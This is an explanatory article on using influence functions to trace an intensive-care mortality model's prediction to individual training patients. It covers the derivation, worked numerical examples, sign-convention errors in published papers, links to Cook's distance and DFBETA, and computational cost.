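# Influence functions as explanations of clinical prediction models

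## Clinical prediction models and two kinds of instance-level explanation

A clinical prediction model is a formula or program, fitted to past patients' records, that gives a patient's probability of an outcome such as death in hospital. An influence function is a statistical formula that estimates how a model's output would change if its developers removed one training example and refitted the model. In a clinical prediction model the training examples are past patients, so an influence function identifies those on whom a new patient's predicted risk most depends.

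An intensive care doctor is reviewing a patient admitted overnight. He is 74 and on a ventilator, with a blood lactate of 6.0 mmol/L (lactate rises when tissues run short of oxygen, and healthy people stay below about 2). A model gives him a 49% risk of dying in hospital, and the doctor wants to know what that prediction is based on. One answer concerns the patient's own lactate, ventilator use and age. Another concerns the patients whose records and outcomes the model was trained on. Research papers call both answers "instance-level explanations".

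### From past patients to a predicted risk

The long-established mortality models in intensive care are mostly logistic regressions. Keegan and Soares (2016), in *What every intensivist should know about prognostic scoring systems and risk-adjusted mortality*, write the general form as

ln(odds of death) = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ

The X's are the patient's measurements, the β's are the model's parameters, and the odds are the probability of death divided by the probability of survival. Raising a measurement by one unit multiplies the odds by e to the power of its β. An invented model for the doctor's patient might read

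ln(odds of death) = −6.0 + 0.04 × age + 0.35 × lactate + 0.9 × ventilated

with "ventilated" equal to 1 or 0. For him the sum is −0.04, which converts to a probability of 49%. Each further mmol/L of lactate multiplies his odds of death by 1.42.

The 0.35 comes from fitting the model, which requires a measure of error called the loss. For a model that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. If a patient with a predicted risk of 5% survives, the loss is 0.05; if that patient dies, it is 3.0. Fitting searches for the parameters that minimize the average loss over all the training patients (the past patients whose records and outcomes the developers use). More complicated models follow the same rule. In *Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model*, Epifano, Glass and colleagues (2023) state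 it for a neural network with three hidden layers, where no single parameter has a meaning a doctor could interpret.

The model outputs a probability, which one patient's outcome can hardly confirm or refute. Keegan and Soares give the example of 1,000 patients with a predicted mortality of 90%. About 100 of them will live, and their survival is evidence that the model works. The doctor therefore cannot judge the 49% prediction from her patient's outcome, which is a good part of the reason to ask what the prediction is based on.

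### Mortality prediction in intensive care

Two families of scores dominate the older literature. *Prognosis Prediction in Adult Intensive Care* (Liberski, Czajka and colleagues, 2026) traces APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation) to 1981 and a dataset of 805 American admissions. Its successor, APACHE II, combines age, chronic illness and the worst values of 12 physiological measurements over 24 hours, and is based on data from 5,815 patients in 13 hospitals. SAPS, the Simplified Acute Physiology Score, began in 1984 with 679 patients in French units. Later versions differ in how much data they need. In Keegan and Soares's comparison, APACHE IV uses 142 variables from the first 24 hours, while SAPS 3 uses 20 from around the hour of admission.

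A doctor who uses such a score never sees the patients whose data were used to build it. With APACHE III, she could not see the full equation either, because it was withheld from publication as company property. Liberski and colleagues caution that developers built and validated these scores mainly to compare groups of patients, for instance between hospitals, and that the scores are less suited to estimating one person's risk.

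Much of the newer work draws on two public databases. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes 53,423 adult intensive care stays at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) covers 200,859 stays at 208 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Both teams removed identifying details from the records. The eICU team also removed free-text notes and kept no key linking records to patients. An explanation can therefore show an eICU training patient only as coded measurements, diagnoses and treatments, and nobody can look up the patient's original chart.

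Death is uncommon in both datasets. It ended 11.5% of adult hospital admissions in MIMIC-III, and 9.0% of eICU stays belonged to patients who died in hospital. A model that predicted survival for everybody would be right about nine times in ten. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients*, Karim, Kim and Jeong (2026) fitted several models to first-day vital signs from 51,598 patients in MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. Of these patients, 5,339 died. The best model had an AUROC of 0.803, which means that it gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived in about 80% of such pairs. Yet only 9% of the patients who died had a predicted risk above 50%.

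The rarity of deaths also matters for explanations. During fitting, each training patient pulls on the parameters in proportion to the gap between the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival) and the predicted risk. In a logistic regression fitted without a penalty on large parameters, these gaps add up to zero across the training patients. With 9 deaths for every 91 survivors, the average gap must be about ten times as large for a patient who died as for one who survived, so the small minority who died exert a large share of the total pull.

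### Explaining a risk by measurements or by other patients

Feature attribution scores each measurement of the index patient, the one whose prediction needs explaining, by how much it contributes to the prediction. The most common method, SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), starts from the model's average output and divides the difference between that average and this patient's output among the measurements. Suppose the average patient in the invented model is 64, has a lactate of 2.0 and has a 30% chance of being on a ventilator. The sum for that average patient is −2.47, a risk of about 8%. In a model this simple, with the measurements treated as independent, each SHAP score is the measurement's parameter times its difference from the average. Lactate contributes 1.40, the ventilator 0.63 and age 0.40, which raises the sum from −2.47 to −0.04. The doctor learns that lactate accounts for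 more than half of the increase.

When measurements interact, SHAP averages each one's contribution over all the orders in which they could enter the calculation, a rule from cooperative game theory. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the index patient, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a small linear model to the results. Epifano and colleagues object that neither method guarantees a faithful account of the original model, and that SHAP fails when measurements are strongly correlated. Measurements in intensive care often are, such as creatinine and blood urea nitrogen, which both follow kidney function.

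SHAP is nonetheless the standard tool. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, which covers patients with sepsis, counted 64 studies that reported an explanation method, most often SHAP. Most of them used it to rank measurements across a whole cohort rather than to interpret single patients. In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that age, oxygen saturation, blood urea nitrogen, lactate and respiratory rate ranked highest in a model fitted to a small public sample of eICU. The list is medically sensible, but lactate was missing from 81.5% of the test records they prepared for their written explanations, and a ranking does not show how many past patients, or which ones, account for the weight the model gives it.

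An explanation by past patients addresses that gap. It consists of training patients, chosen by some rule. Suppose that the developers fitted the invented model to 500 people, and that three of them were these:

| Training patient | Age | Lactate | Ventilated | Model's risk for this patient | Outcome | Index patient's risk after removal and refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73 | 5.8 | yes | 46% | died | 47.9% |
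| B | 55 | 11.0 | yes | 72% | survived | 51.4% |
| C | 30 | 1.0 | no | 1% | survived | 49.0% |

The last column gives the removal effect, which is the change in the index patient's predicted risk if the developers refitted the model without one training patient. Removing A, who died, lowers the risk by 1.1 percentage points. Removing B raises it by 2.4 points, because B survived a very high lactate and so reduced the weight that the model gives to lactate. Removing C makes no visible difference. These effects are compatible with the SHAP scores, which divide up a prediction from a finished model, while the removal effects show how much that prediction depends on particular people in the training data.

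Two related papers use the term "instance-level explanation" differently. In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians and used the heading "Instance Level Explanations" for examples taken from the data, meaning past patients. They discussed the importance of one patient's measurements separately, under "Feature Importance". Epifano and colleagues cite those interviews as evidence that clinicians want instance-level explanations, but they give the users of their mortality app a score for each of 12 inputs. They compute these scores with influence functions, so a reader who sees that term in a paper on mortality prediction cannot assume that doctors are shown any past patients.

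### Where the idea came from

Studying an estimate by removing data is much older than machine learning. In 1974 the statistician Frank Hampel described the influence curve, which gives the change in an estimate when one value receives a tiny amount of extra weight. He worked in robust statistics, which studies estimates that a few odd observations cannot upset. The textbook chapter *Influential Instances* gives the example of ten people's incomes. If the highest earner made ten times as much, the mean would shift a great deal but the median would not change. In 1977 R. Dennis Cook introduced a regression diagnostic, now called Cook's distance, which is the scaled sum of squared changes in all the predictions when one observation is left out and the model is refitted. Cook and Sanford Weisberg's 1982 book on regression diagnostics contains the classic result for the shift in the parameters.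 Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the idea to modern machine learning, with approximations that made it workable for neural networks. They noted that earlier explanation methods took the model as fixed, while they wanted to explain where the model came from. Methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training examples are now called training data attribution.

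### Similar patients and influential patients

An influential training patient need not resemble the patient whose prediction is being explained, though it is easy to assume so. Review articles encourage this assumption. *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (Sierra-Botero, Molina-Taborda and colleagues, 2024) describes influence functions as a way to find the training points that the model treats as "closer" to a new case, though it measures that closeness by the effect of removal. The clinicians whom Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed also took explanation by examples to mean finding similar patients.

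Similarity depends only on patients' measurements, not on how the model uses them, whereas a patient is influential if refitting the model without them would change the index patient's prediction. In the table, patient A closely resembles the index patient. Patient B is 19 years younger and has almost twice the lactate, yet removing B changes the prediction more than twice as much as removing A.

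Koh and Liang, who worked through the comparison for logistic regression, give two reasons for this. First, training patients with a high loss have more influence, and B, who survived a predicted risk of 72%, has a loss of 1.28 against 0.77 for A. Second, influence depends on how strongly the remaining data resist a change in the parameters. Few patients have a lactate of 11, so without B the data constrain the lactate parameter only weakly. Removing an unremarkable patient from a crowded part of the data can have almost no effect on the model, since hundreds of others support the same parameters.

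How far influence follows similarity also depends on the model. Koh and Liang compared two image classifiers, both trained on 900 pictures of dogs and 900 of fish, and both correct about the same test picture of a fish. One was a support vector machine that relies on distances between pictures. In that model, training pictures had less influence the less they resembled the test picture, and the fish most similar to it mostly helped the classification. The other was a neural network previously trained on a large image collection. Influence in that model depended much less on resemblance, and the fifth most helpful picture for recognising the fish was a dog. This single test picture shows that influence can diverge from similarity, but not how often it does.

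Some prediction methods use only similarity. Lee, Maslove and Dubin (2015), in *Personalized Mortality Prediction Driven by Electronic Medical Data*, tested one that they call death counting on 17,152 admissions from MIMIC-II, an earlier release of the Boston database. They represented each patient as a list of first-day measurements and other facts, and measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 for identical patients and −1 for opposite ones. The predicted risk was the death rate among the most similar past patients. If 49 of the nearest 100 died, for example, the prediction was 49%. The AUROC was 0.759 with 10 neighbours, peaked at 0.797 with 100, and fell to 0.779 with 500. SAPS reached 0.658 on the same data, but it was a weak baseline because it was entered as a single summary number, while death counting used dozens of separate measurements.

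Death counting needs no extra method to explain a prediction by past patients, because the prediction is calculated entirely from the hundred neighbours. Similarity and influence can still differ. If a neighbour who died is removed, the 101st most similar patient moves into the hundred. If that patient also died, the prediction stays at 49%, and removing the neighbour has no effect, however close the match. If that patient survived, the prediction drops by one percentage point. Patients further down the list have no effect on this prediction. Logistic regressions and neural networks have no such cut-off. All the training patients help to set the same parameters, so any of them may affect the prediction for the man with the lactate of 6.0.

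## Calculating how one past patient affects a prediction

To find out how much each training patient affects the predicted risk for the man with the lactate of 6.0, the developers could refit the model without each patient in turn and record how the man's risk changes. With a training set the size of MIMIC-III, they would have to refit the model more than 53,000 times. An influence function avoids this by giving the rate at which the model's parameters would change if one training patient were given slightly more weight. The developers can use that rate to estimate the effect of removing the patient.

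### From a little extra weight to a removal effect

Write θ for the model's parameters, z for one training patient (measurements and outcome together) and L(z, θ) for the loss on that patient. The fitted parameters θ̂ minimize the average loss over the n training patients:

R(θ) = (1/n) [L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

Developers often add to R a penalty on large parameters, which doesn't change the derivation. The steps below follow the appendix to *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) gives the same derivation line by line.

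Every training patient starts with a weight of 1/n. Give patient z a small extra weight ε. The best parameters now depend on ε, and θ̂(ε) is whatever minimizes

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At the lowest point of a smooth curve the slope is zero. With several parameters the slope becomes a list called the gradient, written ∇, whose entries give the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases. At the new best fit the whole list must be zero:

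∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0

This holds for every small ε, so the left-hand side never changes as ε changes, and its derivative with respect to ε is zero as well. Taking that derivative at ε = 0 gives

H · dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. It records how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move, or in other words how sharply the average loss curves upwards around the best fit. Solving for the movement of the parameters gives the influence function:

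dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Removing patient z means cancelling the weight of 1/n that the patient already had, so ε = −1/n. If the parameters keep moving at the same rate over that whole step, then

θ̂ without z − θ̂ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

All the steps before this one are exact. This step is approximate because it uses a rate that holds for a tiny change to estimate the effect of removing the patient completely.

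The doctor cares about one patient's prediction and not about the parameters. Let f(θ) be the model's output for the index patient. By the chain rule, the change in f is the change in the parameters multiplied by the sensitivity of f to each of them:

removal effect ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The raised T means that the entries of the two lists are multiplied in pairs and then added.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇L measures how the training patient's loss changes with each parameter. In a logistic regression it equals (p − y)x, the gap between predicted risk p and outcome y multiplied by the list of measurements x. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ converts this gradient into a change in the parameters, which is smaller for parameters that data from many patients constrain. When two measurements are correlated, H⁻¹ also makes the gradient for one parameter shift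 the other. Finally, ∇f describes how the index patient's output responds to the change in the parameters. If f is the log-odds of a logistic regression, ∇f is the index patient's measurements. A shift of any size in the ventilator parameter therefore has no effect on the output for an index patient who is breathing unaided.

### Six patients and one slope

The calculation can be done by hand for a model whose only parameter is a slope, θ. The model's only input is a standardized lactate x, which is 0 at the average lactate and 1 at one standard deviation above it. There is no intercept, so the predicted risk at an average lactate is fixed at 50%. That would be absurd in a real mortality model, but it keeps the example to one parameter. The developers minimize the mean loss over six patients plus a penalty of 0.05θ². The index patient has x = 1.5.

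The best slope is 0.910. The index patient's log-odds are therefore 1.5 × 0.910 = 1.365, a risk of 79.7%.

The third training patient died with a lactate half a standard deviation below average. The model predicts a risk of 38.8% for this patient, so p − y is −0.612, and multiplying by x = −0.5 gives a gradient of +0.306. The gradient is positive because a steeper slope would increase the loss on this patient, whose death at a low lactate is evidence against a strong effect of lactate. For the Hessian, the average of p(1 − p)x² over the six patients is 0.229, and the penalty adds 0.100, for a total of 0.329. Removing patient 3 would therefore raise the slope by an estimated 0.306 / (6 × 0.329) = 0.155.

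To check this, drop patient 3 and fit again, keeping the other five patients' weights at one sixth and the penalty as it was. The slope rises by 0.169, and the index patient's risk goes from 79.7% to 83.5%. The same calculation for all six patients gives:

| Training patient | Lactate x | Outcome | Model's risk for this patient | Gradient | Estimated change in slope | Change in slope after refitting | Removal effect on index patient's risk, after refitting |
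|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | survived | 20.3% | −0.305 | −0.155 | −0.181 | −4.7 points |
| 2 | −1.0 | survived | 28.7% | −0.287 | −0.145 | −0.155 | −4.0 points |
| 3 | −0.5 | died | 38.8% | +0.306 | +0.155 | +0.169 | +3.8 points |
| 4 | 0.5 | survived | 61.2% | +0.306 | +0.155 | +0.169 | +3.8 points |
| 5 | 1.0 | died | 71.3% | −0.287 | −0.145 | −0.155 | −4.0 points |
| 6 | 2.0 | died | 86.1% | −0.279 | −0.141 | −0.181 | −4.8 points |

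Removing a patient who died raises another patient's predicted risk here because the six patients affect only the model's slope, and a death at low lactate makes that slope flatter. Patient 4, who survived with above-average lactate, flattens the slope by the same amount, so the two rows match. In a model with an intercept, removing a death would also tend to lower everyone's predicted risk, which would partly offset the increase.

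The index patient's closest neighbours are patients 5 and 6, each half a standard deviation away. The estimates rank both among the least influential, with patient 6 last. In the refits, however, removing patient 6 has the largest effect, though only slightly. Removing patient 1, at the far end of the lactate range, has almost the same effect, while patients 5 and 2 tie for the smallest. Closeness to the index patient doesn't determine these rankings because the model has only one parameter, the slope. Each removal changes the index patient's log-odds by the change in slope multiplied by that patient's x, so choosing a different index patient would scale all six changes by the same factor and leave their order as it was.

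A refit has to treat the penalty the same way the formula does. Koh and Liang include the penalty in each patient's loss, so removing a patient also removes one n-th of the penalty. Under that convention, the estimate for patient 3 becomes 0.201 and the refit gives 0.237. Software that minimizes the *mean* loss plus a fixed penalty does the same thing when the dataset shrinks from six patients to five. With tens of thousands of patients, the discrepancy from treating the penalty differently is tiny, but so is the effect of removing any one patient, and a careless analyst could mistake that discrepancy for an error in the influence function.

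### What the formula assumes

The loss must have first and second derivatives with respect to the parameters. Logistic regressions and many neural networks meet this condition. *Influential Instances* points out that random forests and boosted trees do not, because they are built from yes-or-no splits. A hospital with a tree-based mortality model would therefore have to refit it without the patient or find another method. A loss with a corner is less of an obstacle. Koh and Liang trained a support vector machine with such a loss and calculated influence from a smoothed version of the loss. For the 100 most influential training images, the estimates correlated at 0.95 with the results of refitting.

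The derivation also assumes that the gradient is exactly zero, so the developers must have trained the model until its loss reached a minimum. If they stopped early, the gradient is not zero and the equation does not hold.

The Hessian may not have an inverse. Suppose that a model includes creatinine twice, once in mg/dL and once in µmol/L. Weight can shift from one parameter to the other without changing any prediction, so the loss is flat in that direction and many pairs of parameter values fit the data equally well. Penalizing large parameters when fitting the model solves this problem. The other common solution, damping, adds a constant to the Hessian's diagonal only when calculating influence. Lyu, Jang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates* that damping stabilizes the calculation but biases the result. In the six-patient model,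 adding 0.1 to the Hessian without changing the fitted slope would shrink the estimate for patient 3 from 0.155 to 0.119, further from the true 0.169. Neural networks often need damping and seldom reach an exact minimum, so their influence estimates need testing against refits.

The remaining assumption is that removing one patient is a small change. It is not small in the example, where each patient is a sixth of the data, and all six estimates are smaller in magnitude than the changes found by refitting. The gap is largest for patient 6, with an estimate of −0.141 against −0.181 from the refit. This patient's extreme lactate supplies 24% of the total curvature, so removing the patient lowers the curvature and lets the fit move further. The influence function does not account for this because it uses the Hessian of the full dataset.

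Statisticians call that 24% the patient's leverage, h. For a logistic regression it equals p(1 − p) xᵀH⁻¹x, where H is now summed over the patients instead of averaged. Dividing the plain estimate by 1 − h corrects for the lost resistance. For patient 6 this gives −0.187, much closer to the refit. For patient 3, whose leverage is 3%, it gives 0.160. All six corrected estimates lie within 0.01 of the refitted changes in slope. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) propose replacing the plain formula with this corrected one, and trace the underlying approximation to a 1981 paper by Daryl Pregibon on logistic regression. When they removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples from five datasets of images, emails and sounds, the plain formula typically underestimated the effect, while the corrected one stayed close to the refits.

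How much this matters for a mortality model depends on how many parameters it has relative to its training patients. In a logistic regression without a penalty, the leverages add up to the number of parameters. With 13 parameters and 50,000 training patients, the average leverage is 0.00026, and dividing by 1 − h changes almost nothing. It matters much more in a model with hundreds of parameters and a few hundred patients, or in any model at the edge of its data, where one patient may be nearly the only source of information about a rare diagnosis. Breheny similarly warns in lecture notes on regression that approximations of this kind are usually good but may be quite far off for a point with very large influence. This is a problem for explanations because the most influential patients are the ones a doctor would be shown.

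Errors also grow when several patients are removed together. The influence function estimates their joint effect by adding their separate effects. For patients 3 and 4, this gives a slope increase of 0.310, whereas refitting without them gives 0.372. Lyu and colleagues derive a bound on the error for a version that uses the Hessian of the remaining data. Under their assumptions, the bound grows with the square of the estimated change in the parameters and is looser where the loss has little curvature.

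### Getting the sign right

Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of *adding* weight to an example, −H⁻¹∇L. For patient 3 it is −0.93, because extra weight on a death at low lactate flattens the slope. Multiplying by −1/n, here −1/6, gives the effect of removing the patient, which is again +0.155. Rubinstein and Hopkins define influence as the effect of dropping an example, so their formula has no minus sign, and they mention the difference in a footnote. Either convention works as long as a paper uses the same one in its words and formulas.

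Published papers often get the sign wrong. Epifano and colleagues, whose mortality app the previous section described, give −H⁻¹∇L as the estimated change from *removing* a training patient, but that is the sign for giving the patient more weight. (The app's scores come from a further formula, for altering a training patient's measurements, so the error may not have reached users.) *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) makes the opposite error, describing the effect of giving an example more weight but omitting the minus sign. *Influential Instances* gives the correct formula for removal but explains it as a step that lowers the loss on the removed example, when removal raises it. Zhu and Cangelosi get the removal step right but reverse the sign in their formula for correcting a wrong label. Even Koh and Liang's paper reverses the sign in one line, about replacing a training example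 with an altered copy, although the next such line is right.

A reversed sign doesn't change the ranking of patients by size of influence, so the error would not show in the list of names, but each patient's effect would appear to go in the opposite direction. A doctor would be told that patient 3, who died with a low lactate, raised the index patient's predicted risk, when patient 3 actually lowered it by almost four percentage points.

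When a patient is removed from the training data, the fit no longer takes that patient's loss into account, so the model's loss on that patient must rise or stay level. Any program that reports a fall has the sign reversed. For example, patient 3 died, and refitting the model without patient 3 lowers that patient's predicted risk from 38.8% to 36.8%. The prediction is worse, and the loss rises from 0.946 to 0.999.

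### Choosing what to explain when the outcome is unknown

So far f has stood for any output of the model. Koh and Liang's best-known formula uses the loss on the index patient, and most later papers do the same. Loss suits their purpose of tracing a model's errors back to its training data. But calculating the loss requires the index patient's outcome, and at the bedside nobody knows yet whether the man with the lactate of 6.0 will live.

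The log-odds of death can be used as the target without knowing the index patient's outcome, and Park and colleagues call them the natural choice for logistic regression. Because the log-odds in a logistic regression are a straight-line function of the parameters, the only error is in the estimated change in the parameters. The estimated effect of removing patient 3 is to raise the index patient's log-odds by 1.5 × 0.155 = 0.233, while refitting the model without patient 3 raises them by 0.253. Using the probability as the target adds a second error, because the curve from log-odds to probability flattens as it nears 100%. For patient 3 the two errors cancel, and the estimate of 3.8 percentage points agrees with the refit. For patient 6 they add up, giving an estimate of −3.4 points against an actual change of −4.8. Estimating the new log-odds first and then converting them to a probability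 avoids most of this second error.

Another option is to assume an outcome for the index patient and use the loss under that outcome. The result then depends heavily on the assumption, even though the model and training data stay the same. In the example, if the assumed outcome is death, removing patient 3 lowers the loss by 0.047, so patient 3 looks harmful to the prediction. If the assumed outcome is survival, the same removal raises the loss by 0.206, so patient 3 looks helpful.

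For a model with one predicted probability, the chain rule makes the gradient of the loss equal to the gradient of the log-odds multiplied by p − y, which here is −0.203 if the index patient died and +0.797 if the patient survived. Switching between log-odds and loss therefore rescales every training patient's score by the same factor. This can flip all the signs, but it doesn't change the order of the scores by absolute size, so a hospital loses no information by choosing the log-odds. Loss-based scores are hard to compare between index patients, because all the scores are small when the index patient's outcome was well predicted.

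Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) met the same difficulty with text classifiers in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*. They wanted to explain the model's prediction whether or not it was right, so they calculated the loss as if the predicted label were true. They also reversed the sign, so that a positive score marks a training example that supports the prediction. This is sensible for choosing between two labels but fits a mortality risk poorly. With a cut-off of 50%, a predicted risk of 49% gives the man in intensive care the label "survives", and a training patient whose removal would raise the man's risk counts as support. At 51% the label becomes "dies", and the same training patient would count as opposition, even though the predicted risk has barely changed. With log-odds as the target, the display can show in both cases that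 the risk would be higher without this patient.

### Cook's distance and DFBETA

Medical statisticians have measured the effect of leaving out one patient for decades, under other names. DFBETA is the difference between the parameters fitted to all the data and the parameters fitted without observation i:

DFBETAᵢ = β̂ − β̂ without i

It is a removal effect on the parameters with the sign reversed, so patient 3 has a DFBETA of −0.169. DFBETAS, with an S, divides each entry by the standard error of its parameter. Cook's distance, which adds up the squared changes in all the predictions, is in symbols:

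Dᵢ = Σⱼ (ŷⱼ − ŷⱼ without i)² / (number of parameters × mean squared error)

In a linear regression both measures have exact formulas that need no refitting. In a logistic regression they don't, and statistical packages fall back on an approximation. SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure*, the manual for a widely used program, gives the change in the parameters as

β̂ − β̂ without j ≈ V xⱼ (yⱼ − pⱼ) / (1 − hⱼ)

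where xⱼ includes a 1 for the intercept and V is the estimated covariance matrix of the parameters. For an ordinary logistic regression, V is the inverse of the summed Hessian. The right-hand side is therefore the influence function with the leverage correction, under the opposite sign convention. The program also reports a counterpart of Cook's distance, called C, built from the same approximation.

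A hospital with a logistic regression can use this output to estimate removal effects for an index patient without new software. The statistician multiplies each DFBETAS value by its standard error to recover the plain DFBETA, then multiplies that by the index patient's value for the same measurement, using 1 for the intercept. Adding up the products and reversing the sign gives the estimated change in log-odds. For patient 3 in the example, the approximate DFBETA is −0.160. With x = 1.5, the estimated change is +0.240, compared with 0.253 from the refit.

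According to the SAS manual, leverage can be very small even for an observation with extreme measurements if its predicted probability is below about 0.1 or above about 0.9. This is because leverage contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a predicted risk of 50% and less than 0.05 at 5%. Most patients in an intensive care database have a low predicted risk, so a search by leverage alone would miss many unusual patients.

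Medical studies still routinely use these diagnostics. Uzay, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *Time-adjusted direct medical costs of moderate-to-severe chronic graft-versus-host disease*, modelled the daily treatment costs of 50 transplant patients. They flagged patients with a Cook's distance above 4/n (0.08 for 50 patients), refitted their models without them and counted a result as stable if it changed by less than 20%. *Sex Differences in Depression and Sleep Disturbance as Inter-Related Risk Factors*, a study of diabetes, used Pregibon's versions of DFBETA and leverage to look for people with undue influence on a logistic regression. Both studies used the diagnostics to check whether a few patients were distorting their overall conclusions.

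A cut-off designed for the whole dataset can miss training patients who affect the prediction for one index patient. In the six-patient example, the largest value of C, with the penalty counted in the Hessian, is about 0.07. The 4/n rule sets the threshold at 0.67 and so flags nobody, but removing any one of the six shifts the index patient's risk by about four or five percentage points. Cook's distance and C also cannot show whether a training patient raised or lowered a prediction, because squaring removes the sign. The SAS manual offers no cut-offs, on the grounds that the distributions of these statistics are generally unknown.

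*Screening positive rate and radiographically confirmed prevalence of scoliosis in Chinese children* reports a similar result in a meta-analysis, whose data points are studies rather than patients. In its model of 23 studies with X-ray confirmation, no study exceeded the thresholds for Cook's distance, leverage or DFBETAS. But when the model was refitted leaving out each study in turn, the association between sample size and prevalence lost statistical significance in three of the 23 refits.

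Cook later moved from deleting observations to changing a model slightly. In *Assessment of Local Influence* (1986), he argued that statistical models are nearly always wrong to some degree, so an analyst should know how much minor perturbations change the results. The extra weight ε at the start of the derivation is one such perturbation. Koh and Liang mainly added the last factor, ∇f, which turns a diagnostic of the dataset into an explanation of one patient's predicted risk.

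## Computing cost and the access a hospital needs

A laptop can estimate the influence of every training patient on a logistic regression in less than a second, but the same formula can take hours or exceed the computer's memory for a neural network. This is because the formula uses the Hessian, which has one row and one column for each parameter. A logistic regression on 12 measurements has 13 parameters, counting the intercept, so its Hessian has 169 entries. One of the two mortality networks that Epifano and colleagues deployed also uses 12 measurements, but its hidden layers of 197, 198 and 112 units give it about 64,000 parameters and a Hessian with about 4 billion entries.

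Besides computing power, a hospital needs the model's parameters and the training patients' records to calculate influence functions. If it buys a commercial model, it may never see them.

### What each calculation costs

For n training patients and p parameters, Zhu and Cangelosi estimate that the exact calculation requires about np² operations to build the Hessian, p³ operations to invert it and p² numbers to store it. Epifano and colleagues had nearly 200,000 training patients. With that many, building the Hessian for the logistic regression takes about 34 million operations, and inverting it takes about 2,200. Even leave-one-out retraining is feasible. If each fit takes seven rounds of similar work, 200,000 fits take about 13 hours at a billion operations per second.

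The network has 64,166 parameters if it has a single output. Its Hessian takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations to build and 16.5 GB to store at four bytes per entry, not counting any working copies for the inversion. Epifano and colleagues fitted this network in 127 passes through the training data, and passes are a convenient unit for comparing methods. The times below assume that one fit takes a minute, and the step counts in the last two rows are illustrative.

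| Method | Passes through the training data | Time | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 25.4 million, once | 139 days | little |
| Full Hessian | about 64,000, once | at least 8 hours, plus the inversion | 16.5 GB or more |
| Conjugate gradients, 100 steps | about 101 per index patient | at least 48 seconds | about 1 MB |
| LiSSA, 5,000 steps of 100 patients each | about 3.5 per index patient | at least 2 seconds | about 1 MB |

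The last three times are minimums because a pass that involves the Hessian takes somewhat longer than an ordinary one. The first two methods do most of their computation once and reuse the results for every index patient. Developers can also spread leave-one-out retraining over many computers. *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024), a software library and benchmark for training data attribution, supplies 5,000 retrained copies each of a logistic regression and a network with 110,000 parameters. Each copy leaves out one of 5,000 training images. A mortality dataset with 200,000 patients would need forty times as many copies.

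### Avoiding the full Hessian

Calculating the removal effect requires only s, the product of the inverse Hessian and the index patient's sensitivities ∇f, rather than the inverse Hessian itself. Koh and Liang calculate s once per index patient and reuse it for every training patient. In the six-patient example, s is 1.5 / 0.329 = 4.56. Multiplying s by patient 3's gradient of 0.306 and dividing by six gives 0.233, the same change in log-odds as before. Repeating the calculation for the other five patients requires only their gradients. For the network, s is a list of 64,166 numbers, and one more pass through the data gives the 200,000 training gradients to multiply by it.

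Software can find s without building the Hessian. Multiplying the Hessian by a list v gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. Automatic differentiation, which already supplies the gradients for training, can calculate this product in about the time a gradient takes.

Conjugate gradients is a standard method that finds s by minimizing ½sᵀHs − ∇fᵀs, which is lowest where Hs = ∇f. Each step moves closer to that point. An exact answer can take as many steps as there are parameters, but far fewer usually give a good approximation. Each step goes through all the training patients, which is slow for a large dataset. Using a random sample at each step would be faster, but *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that conjugate gradients tends to struggle with the resulting noise, and that LiSSA-type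 iterations are therefore the usual choice.

LiSSA starts with r = ∇f and repeats one update:

r ← ∇f + r − α(H + λI)r

Here λ is the damping and α is a step size small enough to keep the updates stable. After enough steps, αr approaches the damped version of s. Each step calculates the product with H from a small random batch of training patients instead of the whole dataset, and averaging several runs reduces the noise. In the six-patient example, with the exact Hessian, α = 1 and no damping, r goes from 1.50 to 2.51 to 3.18 and reaches 4.50 after ten steps, close to the true 4.56.

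Convergence is much slower in directions where the data only weakly constrain the parameters. With α = 1, each step multiplies the remaining error by one minus the curvature. If the curvature in some direction is 0.001, reaching 99% of the answer takes about 4,600 steps. Damping of 0.01 cuts this to about 420, but makes the answer in that direction 11 times too small. If the network has not reached a minimum, the curvature in some directions may be negative, and r then grows at every step instead of converging. Damping larger than the size of the most negative curvature prevents this. Zhu and Cangelosi also recommend replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation whose curvature is never negative.

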